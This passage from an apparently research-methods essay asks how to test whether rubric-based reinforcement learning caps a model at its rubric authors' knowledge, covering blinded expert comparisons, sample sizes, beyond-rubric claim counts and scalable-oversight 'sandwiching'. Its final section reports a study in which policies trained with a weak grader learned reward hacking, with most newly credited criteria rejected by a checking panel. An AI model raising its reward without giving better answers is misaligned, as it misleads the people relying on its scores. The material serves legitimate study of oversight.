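*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a similar review. Subspecialist cardiologists compared two assessments of each case, one by a general cardiologist alone and one by a general cardiologist with help from AMIE, a medical language model. The subspecialists didn't know which was which. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of the 107 pairs and the unassisted one in 32.7%. A test of the cap could use the same design, replacing the general cardiologists with rubric authors and the assisted assessments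 with the policy's answers.

### Which answers to compare

Reviewers need three answers to each question: one from the rubric-trained policy, one from the same policy before training, and one from the authors. The authors should write theirs with the same time and resources they had when they wrote the rubrics.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Trained policy and authors | Whether the strict cap holds |
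| Untrained policy and authors | Whether the policy had a lead to lose |
| Trained and untrained policy | Whether training made the answers better or worse |

For a pull-down, the last comparison has to use questions on which the untrained policy was ahead of the authors.

Existing studies usually compare the trained model with its starting point but leave out answers from the rubrics' authors. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning in simulated clinical encounters and had clinicians compare it with its starting point, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 97 cases. *CLR-voyance* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics that account for how the patient's case turned out. Four physicians, two senior and two junior, compared its answers with those of its base model and two other models. Neither comparison included an answer from a rubric's author.

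In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compare each model's work with that of an experienced person in the same job. But the models aren't versions of one policy before and after training, so the results can't isolate the effect of training.

### Hiding the source

Removing names isn't enough to hide who wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style or content of the answers. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. *MedBot vs RealDoc*, which compared physicians' and models' replies to patients, had to exclude four replies from one model because they included a statement that an AI had written them.

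The simplest way to hide who wrote each answer is to give the authors and both versions of the policy the same template and word limit, then delete any remark about who is writing. Researchers could also have another model rewrite all the answers in one style. That hides more, but the rewriting model might correct a mistake or drop a warning, so researchers would have to check every answer against the original. At the end, they can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the source of each answer. The blinding worked if the guesses are no better than chance.

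The effect of blinding on reviewers' scores is uncertain. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians gave models' answers a median of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. But the physicians had generated the unblinded answers themselves, while other people had generated the blinded ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blinding. Blinding takes little effort, and without it a sceptic can attribute the result to reviewers' attitudes to AI.

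Showing reviewers the rubric before they decide is a more serious problem. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an annotator compared a rubric-trained policy with an untrained base model on 100 science questions, without model names and in random order. The annotator preferred the trained policy on 72 questions and the base model on 6, but had the reference answer and the titles of the criteria while deciding. The result supports the study's claim about how well the reward worked. As a test of the cap, it is almost circular, because it mainly shows that the trained policy's answers fit the rubric better.

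Reviewers may also hand the work to a chatbot. Goel and colleagues caught one annotator doing this in a pilot of the human study in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They then added white text to the instructions. Annotators wouldn't see it, but anyone who pasted the instructions into a chatbot would include it. One hidden line asked for a particular phrase in the written justification.

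### What to ask the reviewers

Three questions cover what a test of the cap needs:

- Which answer would you rather act on?
- What factual errors does each answer contain?
- Does either answer make a correct and important point that the other lacks?

The last question is about points the authors missed, but blinded reviewers can't know which answer is the authors', so researchers identify those points after revealing the sources. In the sodium bicarbonate case, a kidney specialist might credit one plan for the observation that the patient's base deficit doesn't match his other results. If the policy wrote that plan and the authors took the figure as correct in theirs, the policy has made a point the authors left out.

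The authors may still have known it, and asking them to choose between the two plans would reveal whether they did. Counting every correct claim in an answer is a more complete measure than asking for one important point, but it takes much more work.

The overall preference mixes knowledge with presentation, so it should be read alongside the other two questions. In *ResidencyRL*, clinicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases, but preferred its management plan in only 75.3%. A policy could win overall by organising its answers better even if it had lost some medical knowledge, and only the error counts would show that loss.

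### The co-scientist study

Goel and colleagues ran one of the most thorough human studies of a rubric-trained policy. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare research plans from the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model than the one that outscored Llama-4-Maverick's reference solutions. Three experts reviewed the plans for each of 100 research goals. With 45 minutes allowed per review, this came to 225 hours.

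Plans from both versions were limited to 750 words. The experts gave their preferences and scored each plan from 1 to 10 before turning to the rubric, and they were instructed not to change those ratings afterwards.

| Question | Reviews favouring the trained policy |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
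| Sounder | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

The trained policy's plans averaged 7.89, compared with 7.31 for the untrained policy's. The experts found the trained policy's plans more thorough but also more complicated. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader, a copy of the untrained policy, was bad at judging whether a plan was efficient. If so, the added complexity reflects a flaw in the reward rather than what the authors knew.

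Afterwards, the experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, which is direct evidence for the necessary-condition reading. But each rubric has ten criteria, so on average a good plan could do without 1.6 of them, and a better plan could lose marks on those.

Goel and colleagues also asked three frontier models to compare the same plans. The models' majority choice matched the experts' on 69.2% of the goals. That is unimpressive, because always picking the trained policy would have matched 70% of the individual reviews. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.297 ± 0.198. Agreement varied a lot between models, from 0.076 for Claude-4-Sonnet to 0.441 for GPT-5-Thinking. The models might be good enough for a rough average over many plans, but they can't replace experts for judging a single plan.

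The study shows that rubric training improved the plans, at least in these experts' opinion, but it doesn't test the cap. The experts rated their own familiarity with each topic, but no separate test showed that they knew more than the authors. In one sense they may well have known less, because the goals came from papers that leading conferences selected as roughly the top 2%. The knowledge in the rubrics came from the researchers who wrote those papers, and those researchers wrote no plans for the comparison. A policy that had moved closer to the authors' competence without reaching it would also have won.

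### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose reviewers really prefer one answer 60% of the time, and researchers want an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgments they need is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx194$$

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The count leaves out ties, so if reviewers have no preference in a fifth of cases, the researchers need about 243 judgments.

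Three reviews of the same question provide less information than three reviews of different questions, because an unusually good answer tends to impress all three reviewers. If $m$ people review each question and their judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of reviews rises by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With three reviews per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, which gives about 310 reviews, or 104 questions.

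| Reviews per question | Questions needed | Reviews in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 2 | 127 | 254 |
| 3 | 104 | 312 |
| 5 | 86 | 430 |

Collecting more reviews per question reduces the number of questions needed but takes more of the reviewers' time. In a test of the cap, questions are usually scarcer than reviewers' time, because each question has to be beyond the authors' knowledge. If one question in five qualifies, the researchers need to start with about 520 to end up with 104.

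A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable guess. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two human graders agreed 71% of the time. If preferences were evenly split and there were no ties, that would mean a correlation of about 0.42, and three reviews per question would then require 119 questions. A first review of a task took their graders 109 minutes on average, at an estimated cost of $86. At that rate, 312 reviews for one of the three comparisons would take about 570 hours and cost about $27,000. Reviewers would have less to read if they ranked all three answers together.

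Goel and colleagues give their 70.0% a margin of 5.3 points, which is almost exactly what 300 independent judgments would produce:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{300}}\approx0.052$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be 6.6 points. Either the calculation treated the reviews as independent, or the three experts on each goal agreed barely more than chance would predict. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The experts were unanimous on 33 of the 100 goals, preferring the trained policy on 31 and the untrained one on 2. Independent reviewers who each preferred the trained policy 70% of the time would be unanimous on about 37 goals, and with a correlation of 0.3 they would be unanimous on about 56.

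The correlation is unlikely to be zero, though. If the experts' choices had nothing to do with the particular plans, the models couldn't have predicted them better than chance. Equal scores for the two plans may also have reduced the number of unanimous goals. So the published margin is probably a little too narrow, but this doesn't threaten the result, because even a margin of 6.6 points would leave the preference above 63%. (The abstract says that experts preferred the trained policy's plans for 70% of goals, but the figure is a share of individual reviews.)

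In other studies the grouping does change the conclusion. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, collected 181 reviews of 43 research projects, some based on people's ideas and some on a model's. When they counted every review separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on four of five measures, including overall quality. When they compared each project's average score instead, none of the differences was significant.

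Judgments also cluster by reviewer. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* had ten non-specialist physicians each compare a chatbot's answers with cardiologists' answers to the same 71 questions. The physicians preferred the chatbot's answers 81.1% of the time overall, but individual physicians' rates ranged from 31.0% to 97.2%. If only three of them had reviewed everything, the result would have depended heavily on who they were. Having many reviewers who each judge a few questions is better, as Goel and colleagues did with about 12 reviews per expert.

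The analysis can allow for both kinds of clustering. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that lets the strength of the preference vary from task to task. A test of the cap could add a similar term for each reviewer. Before collecting any judgments, that study also fixed the rule for choosing which model outputs to show, so the researchers could not pick favourable examples.

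Many comparisons are too small for this purpose. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) compared two rubric-trained models on 30 pairs of reports. With 30 independent judgments, researchers would detect a true 60% preference less than one time in five. The cardiology study's 107 pairs work out to 50 wins for the assisted assessments, 35 losses and 22 ties. The study reports a p-value of 0.02, but a sign test, which ignores ties, gives about 0.13, so the subspecialists' preference is less certain than the reported value suggests.

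Researchers can detect a pull-down with fewer judgments if reviewers compare the trained and untrained answers directly. This takes 194 judgments if reviewers prefer the untrained answer 60% of the time. Researchers could instead measure how often reviewers prefer the policy to the authors before and after training, but detecting a fall from 65% to 55% would then take about 376 independent judgments for each version, or 752 in all.

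### When nobody is stronger than the authors

This procedure needs a reviewer who knows more than the authors. Developers of frontier models hire leading specialists to write rubrics, and for some questions nobody may know more than those specialists. Goel and colleagues faced a similar problem with automatic graders. They could check their policy with stronger models during development, but they point out that developers of a frontier model have no stronger model to use and would need human experts. If those experts also wrote the rubric, no individual is left to referee.

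One reply is that a team with tools and time can know more than any of its members. An author might spend an hour on a rubric, while three specialists could spend two days checking a single answer against the literature and the patient's full record.

But a team with an AI assistant isn't necessarily stronger than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people who judged answers with a model's help. Structured ways of using that help did no better overall than just consulting the model, even in the second study, where participants were more committed and could check facts on the open web. The researchers conclude that it is hard to help people outperform a model that is already accurate. A team should therefore have to beat the rubric authors on the same qualifying test that individual reviewers take.

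Another reply is to wait for the outcome, because a reviewer who knows how a case ended can judge a treatment plan better than a more skilled physician who doesn't. Si and colleagues show how much seeing the results can change a verdict. In an earlier study, experts had compared research ideas from people with ideas from a model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, which took 103 hours on average. New reviewers judged the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

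| Overall score, out of 10 | Human ideas | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone carried them out | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Afterwards | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas started ahead but ended behind. Their final deficit could be chance, but their larger fall was statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about Goel and colleagues' finding that experts expected better outcomes from the trained policy's plans in 73.4% of reviews. Those experts were also predicting the outcomes of plans that nobody had carried out.

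Measuring outcomes is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each finished project. At those rates, carrying out both the trained and untrained policies' plans for 104 goals would cost about $550,000, before computing costs. A single outcome is also a noisy measure, since a good plan can fail and a patient can recover despite bad advice. Researchers could save money by measuring outcomes for only a small sample and checking whether the reviewers' earlier preferences predicted them.

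The easiest reply is to run the test in a field where stronger experts exist. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, and the experts judge the result. Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Their non-experts answered two sets of hard questions by talking to a model, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well".

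Later work uses larger tasks instead of questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user guides a strong model on software that the user lacks the skill to specify or check. An expert who takes no part in the work judges how well the resulting document matches what the user wanted.

Medical students could write rubrics to train a model that already knows more medicine than they do, and specialists could review its answers. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with general physicians writing the rubrics, and again with specialists writing them and subspecialists reviewing the answers. If the model keeps its lead over all three groups of authors, that is some reason to expect the same at the frontier. If it loses more of its lead as the authors get better, the result from the students alone would have been misleading. The model has to be less competent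 than the reviewers throughout, so the experiment may need an older or smaller model than the ones developers now sell.

Even a consistent result might not carry over to rubrics written by leading specialists. If a student's criterion is wrong, the correction is usually in textbooks and appears many times in the policy's training data. But the correction to a leading specialist's mistake may appear in only a few recent papers or nowhere. The policy then rarely gives the right answer, so it is more likely to learn the mistake. Researchers can approximate this situation with less expert authors by choosing questions that the policy answers correctly only some of the time before rubric training.

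## Counting correct content that the rubric does not ask for

Blinded reviewers can say which answer is better, but not whether it is better because it meets the authors' criteria more fully or because it contains something the rubric doesn't ask for. To find out, researchers can split each answer into single claims and set aside those that a criterion covers. The remaining claims are *beyond-rubric content*. On the target reading, training should make correct beyond-rubric content rarer, at least where the authors didn't know it, whereas on the necessary-condition reading such content can survive training.

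The count takes four steps:

1. Split each answer into claims that state one thing and make sense on their own.
2. Match each claim to a criterion, or mark it as beyond the rubric.
3. Ask stronger experts, who don't know which policy made the claim, whether each beyond-rubric claim is true.
4. Ask them how much it would matter to somebody acting on the answer.

Here is an invented example of one policy's answers to the same medical question:

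| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 12 | 20 |
| Claims that match a criterion | 7 | 13 |
| Beyond-rubric claims | 5 | 7 |
| Correct beyond-rubric claims | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy of beyond-rubric claims | 80% | 57% |

The policy still makes four correct claims beyond the rubric, but it now makes three false ones, up from one. This pattern is realistic because rubric-trained answers tend to grow longer and contain more false claims.

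A claim's truth and importance need separate marks. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a model to label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, which separates true but irrelevant claims from false ones. However, the model checks claims against a reference answer and retrieved documents, so it might label a correct claim "unverifiable" if the reference lacks it. Claims with that label should go to the experts instead of counting as errors.

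### How well models split and match claims

Models seem to be good at splitting answers into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misreported the answer, and another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. But the answers covered biographies and similar factual subjects. Medical advice may be harder to split because it often includes conditions, such as "unless the potassium is low".

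Even a faithful split can distort the count, because cutting the same text into more or fewer claims changes the share that are true (*DecMetrics*, 2025). If the splitter cut each of the trained answer's four correct claims in two, accuracy would rise from 57% to 73% (8 out of 11). A splitter can also alter a claim, for example by correcting a wrong date of birth. Asking the splitter to repair its own work is risky, because it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones (*CREDENCE*, 2026). Researchers should run the same splitter on trained and untrained answers in random order, merge duplicates and check a sample by hand.

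To match claims to rubric criteria, researchers could adapt the instructions in *Rubricon*. There, a model decides whether a rubric covers, partly covers or doesn't cover each requirement in a prompt, and it has to cite the relevant criterion. General criteria such as "the response is well-organized" don't count. Researchers should exclude them when matching claims too, because almost any claim could fall under "gives accurate medical information".

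It is less clear how reliable the matching would be. The closest evidence concerns graders that decide whether an answer meets a criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared several such graders with human ratings on 500 general prompts and 500 expert ones. It measured AUC, the chance that a grader ranks a criterion that people judged met above one they judged unmet, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones.

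Matching errors can produce a false gain in new claims. Suppose the matcher misses the right criterion for 10% of the covered claims, and all the missed claims are true. In the example, this adds an average of 0.7 correct "new" claims per answer before training and 1.3 after it, because the trained answer has more covered claims. The policy would seem to have gained 0.6 new claims per answer.

### New to the rubric or new to the author

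Rubric authors know far more than they write down, so they may already know a correct claim that their rubric omits. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that adds criteria to a starting rubric. For 20 medical questions, annotators with experience of medical rubrics found 118 valid and distinct additions, about six per question. The annotators could see that these were valid, so an experienced author could probably have written many of them.

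The extra step is to show the author each beyond-rubric claim, without saying who made it, and record one of three responses:

- **Knew it.** The author had the knowledge and left it out, perhaps to keep the rubric short. The claim is no evidence that the policy knows more than the author.
- **Accept it now.** The author wouldn't have made the point but can see that it is right. The claim counts against the strict cap, which concerns the answers authors can give themselves.
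- **Reject it.** A stronger expert looks at the author's reasons and the evidence, and settles the matter. A claim that the expert upholds is beyond what the author can even recognise, so it bears on all three versions of the cap.

People tend to overstate what they knew once they have seen the answer. Researchers can estimate the overstatement by mixing in plausible false claims. For example, an author might say "knew it" to 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. If the author also says it to 20% of the true claims they didn't know, they actually knew (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50%, of the true claims.

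In the example, the same four correct claims could have come about in very different ways:

| Author's response to the correct beyond-rubric claims | Before training | After training, case A | After training, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Accepts it now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects it, but a stronger expert upholds it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In case A, the policy has replaced two points that the author would have got wrong with two that the author already knew. If this happened across hundreds of questions, it would support the target reading, even though the total stayed the same. Case B fits the necessary-condition reading, since training didn't change the policy's extra knowledge. Without the author's responses, a steady total is weak evidence for the necessary-condition reading, but it can't rule out case A.

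Neither reading explains the fall in accuracy. The two additional false claims match no criterion, so the policy didn't learn them from the rubric, and a rubric that only rewards content doesn't discourage them. False claims that do match a criterion should be counted separately, because they may be the author's mistakes.

### Controlling for length

A longer answer has more chances to say something new. In the example, the trained and untrained answers make the same number of correct claims that the rubric does not ask for, but the trained answer is two thirds longer, so these claims fall from 33% of all claims to 20%.

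Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers in pairs. The trained model's win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the gain disappeared on the version of the test that corrects for length, where the win rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%.

Setting the same word limit for both policies is the simplest control, but it can falsely suggest that training pulled the model down. The trained policy may fill the space with points that earn marks and leave out a correct point beyond the rubric that it still knows. A better control is to ask the untrained policy for an answer as long as the trained policy's. If the untrained policy then makes six correct beyond-rubric claims and the trained policy makes four, the difference counts as a loss. Researchers should report results with and without a limit. They should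 also report both the number of correct beyond-rubric claims and the accuracy of all beyond-rubric claims, because a policy can reach perfect accuracy by making only one safe claim.

### Adding the missing criteria

Counting the correct claims in a policy's answers that go beyond the rubric doesn't show whether the rubric limited the policy. To test that, researchers can turn the best of those claims into new criteria, train again and see whether quality rises. If it does, the old rubric was limiting the policy.

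A fair version of the test starts from one policy already trained on the original rubrics. One copy continues training on those rubrics and another on the extended ones, so that extra training can't explain the difference. A third copy should train on rubrics extended with the same number of criteria drawn from ordinary answers, to check whether any longer rubric would help. Stronger experts then compare the answers. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) continued training from a shared checkpoint in this way, and the revised rubric led to higher scores for all three types of video script tested. But it revised existing criteria instead of adding new ones, and writing scripts requires little specialist knowledge.

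A gain can mean two things, depending on where the new criteria come from. If they come from the policy's own answers, those answers already contained something valuable that the old reward didn't count. If they come from a stronger model's answers, the new rubric contains knowledge that the old one lacked, and we would also expect this result if rubrics cap a policy at the level of whoever supplies their content. The gain doesn't show a pull-down in either case.

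### Criteria from the policy's own answers

Rezaei and colleagues drew their new criteria from the policy's answers. At each training step, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to a question. Each pair had one answer from the current policy and one from either the initial policy or the previous step's policy. o3-mini turned the differences into criteria, removed duplicates and added about eight criteria to the human-written list. The researchers instructed it to base each criterion on one of the answers and not on its own knowledge.

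These are the results for policies trained on expert rubrics in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The scores in the first column are based only on human-written criteria and come from questions held out from training. GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K are tests with known answers.

| Criteria used in training | Expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.6 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
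| Human-written | 39.2 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs (initial policy) | 41.4 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 41.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Criteria from pairs raised the expert score by 2.2 or 2.3 points over human-written rubrics alone. The gains on the exams are too small to mean much. The largest gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four more correct answers out of 198. On AlpacaEval, after training on general prompts, the new criteria raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.0% to 31.5% or 30.4%, which suggests that they did more than make answers longer.

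This hardly shows that the policy surpassed the authors' competence. The policy earned about 40% of the marks on the experts' criteria, so it still had a lot to learn from them. Many of the new criteria concerned evidence, practicality and organisation, which the human authors surely understood. o3-mini also selected which differences to reward and by how much, so the rubric partly reflected its judgment even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

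Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume that an answer's true value is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. If $g_U$ is the ideal training update and $g_R$ the one the rubric produces, then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

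where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The less weight is missing, the closer the update has to be to the ideal one. But the argument assumes that every criterion already on the rubric is correct and has the right weight. In other words, it takes the necessary-condition reading for granted and doesn't cover rubrics with wrong criteria.

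Later tests of the method had mixed results. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from *EvoRubric*, compared the method with fixed physician-written rubrics on the hard part of HealthBench. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored about the same with the evolving criteria (37.74) as with the fixed rubrics (38.33). A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 23.75 before reinforcement learning, 27.75 after training with the fixed rubrics, and 8.04 after training with the evolving criteria. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the low score may be due to a single bad run, but added criteria don't always help.

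Guan and colleagues provide better evidence that expert rubrics can leave some of a policy's ability unused. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, writes the new criteria itself, and a frozen copy of the original model screens them. On 500 held-out HealthBench questions, the average score over three runs was 41.83 after training on expert rubrics alone and 44.64 when the policy's criteria were added. A larger model did the grading, but no stronger model suggested what to reward. When GPT-4.1 added criteria to a model-written rubric, the score was 42.25, compared with 45.13 when the policy added them. The policy was trained to write criteria and GPT-4.1 wasn't, so this comparison doesn't show which model knows more, but it does show that the gain needn't come from a more capable author.

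Annotators judged 75 of 192 criteria invalid without the screening, compared with 8 of 157 with it. Of those 75, 30 conflicted with the facts. A test that adds criteria without screening them could show no gain simply because the new criteria were bad.

As with other HealthBench results, the extra 2.81 points can't represent knowledge that physicians lack. The policy's criteria may have helped by separating answers that the expert rubric scored the same. In a blinded comparison with policies trained on another model's additions, reviewers preferred answers from Guan and colleagues' policy, mainly because the answers were concise and relevant. The results were close on factual correctness.

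### Criteria from stronger models' answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, drew their new criteria from models stronger than their policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric from the question alone, then revised it to tell two answers apart by adding, rewriting, splitting or deleting criteria. In the longer version, it revised the rubric four times, each time using the two answers that scored highest on the current rubric. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "diverse" ones from 16 frontier models.

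These are the results for medicine. GPT-4.1 judged the win rate, in comparisons with Qwen3-8B. HealthBench scores run up to 1.

| Answers used to revise the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training (starting policy) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| None (original rubric) | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
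| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The HealthBench score is better evidence than the win rate, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. One good pair didn't improve the HealthBench score, so revising the rubric wasn't enough without better answers. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% with the original rubric to 49.6% with great and diverse pairs, and the score on an expert-written benchmark rose from 0.269 to 0.302.

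The same model wrote every rubric, so its own knowledge stayed the same and only the answers it saw changed. The original rubrics were therefore limiting the policy, but the improvement came from models more capable than the policy. Like the search-based rubrics for DR Tulu, this result shows that a better-informed author writes more useful criteria, but not that a policy can surpass the best source the rubric's author has seen.

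One of the revisions shows why the author's knowledge needs a separate check. A girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, and two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. Both scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and made several smaller changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. GPT-4.1 had almost certainly already read that this condition calls for a scan, even though its original rubric didn't ask for one.

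Zhang and colleagues also explain why differences between very good answers matter so much. Rank all the answers the starting policy might give by their reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If $q(u)$ is the true quality rank of the answer with reward rank $u$, the average quality after training is a weighted average of these ranks:

$$\bar q=\frac{\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 w(u)\,du},\qquad w(u)=e^{u/\beta}$$

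where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The weight $w(u)$ grows quickly. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the top answer counts about 148 times as much as the median one, so ranking errors among the best answers do the most damage. Any answers that beat the author's are likely to be in this group, and a rubric that gives them all full marks can't rank them. But the ranking includes only answers that the starting policy might give, so the formula can't say what a rubric does to insights that the policy never produces.

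### Hard cases for the count

Some true additions are irrelevant, and it takes expertise to tell which. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the researchers present this as a desirable point that the rubric misses. Another adds that the calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which they call accurate but unnecessary.

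A chemist might reverse both verdicts. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the reaction isn't specific to carbon dioxide, and a criterion based on the claim that it is would reward a mistake. The remark about solubility is close to something useful, because bubbling in too much carbon dioxide dissolves the solid again and the liquid clears. Experts need to judge how much the extra content matters to the person who asked. The grading instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) are a reasonable starting point, since they give credit for extra content only if it is correct, relevant and not redundant, among other conditions. They also tie that credit to an existing criterion, but a count of content beyond the rubric would have to drop that condition.

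A better method can make a criterion unnecessary. Suppose kidney specialists prefer a plan for the sodium bicarbonate patient that starts with a small dose, repeats the blood tests after two hours and sets each later dose by the results. This plan doesn't need the total deficit, so it fails the criteria for the formula, the 780 mEq and the 150 mEq. With the training values, its reward is at most 0.49. The count would include the plan's new steps, but it wouldn't show that the missing steps don't matter. It might even be higher for the worse plan, because one good decision can replace several lines of arithmetic.

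Reviewers should therefore also mark, for each criterion an answer failed, whether a good answer had to meet it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) labels criteria "Misaligned or Rigid" when they require something the question doesn't and so penalise good answers. For law exams, *SoK* proposes separate routes to credit for alternative solutions. In an added-criteria test, this would mean rewriting the criterion to accept either method. Of the revisions that Zhang and colleagues classified, 5.6% broadened a criterion to allow more than one approach.

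The hardest case is a correct claim that contradicts a criterion. For example, an answer may put the same patient's base deficit at about 23 instead of 40, which contradicts the criterion requiring 780 mEq. A matcher that checks only for shared subject matter would mark this claim as covered, and the count would omit the policy's most valuable correction. The matcher therefore needs a "contradicts" label, and the rubric's author and then a stronger expert should review every claim that receives it.

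Correct claims that contradict the rubric should be counted separately, because they should decline first if training pulls the model down to the rubric writers' level. Most content beyond the rubric doesn't affect the reward, but a correct contradiction lowers it. If contradictions that the experts judge correct become rarer with training while other correct additions hold steady, the likely cause is wrong criteria in the rubric.

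Adding a criterion doesn't solve this problem if the wrong one stays. If the rubric gained a criterion for noticing the mismatch, a policy could earn full marks by pointing it out and then calculating 780 mEq anyway. The test has to replace the wrong criterion, and revisions based on comparing good answers may rarely do that. Only 0.9% of the changes that Zhang and colleagues classified corrected errors or aligned criteria with the intended standard.

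## Telling a knowledge ceiling from grader error and over-optimisation

A policy can stop improving, or get worse, for reasons unrelated to what the rubric authors know. The grader may give credit for things the answer doesn't contain, or the rubric may lack penalties for padding and mistakes. Training may have gone on too long, or it may already have drawn out all the ability the policy had. Researchers have to rule out these causes before they can attribute the result to limits in the authors' knowledge.

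The most detailed evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without giving better answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, using model-generated rubrics. They trained twice in each subject, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but did not influence training.

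### A weak grader

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, compared with about 92% for the strong one. The researchers then measured how much of what the policy seemed to learn was real. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that the panel rejected:

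$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{k\in K_t} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k\in K_t} w_k}$$

Here $E_t$ is the *exploitation rate* at checkpoint $t$, and $K_t$ is the set of criteria, across all questions, that the training grader credits at that checkpoint but didn't at the previous one. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it and 0 otherwise. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

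With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

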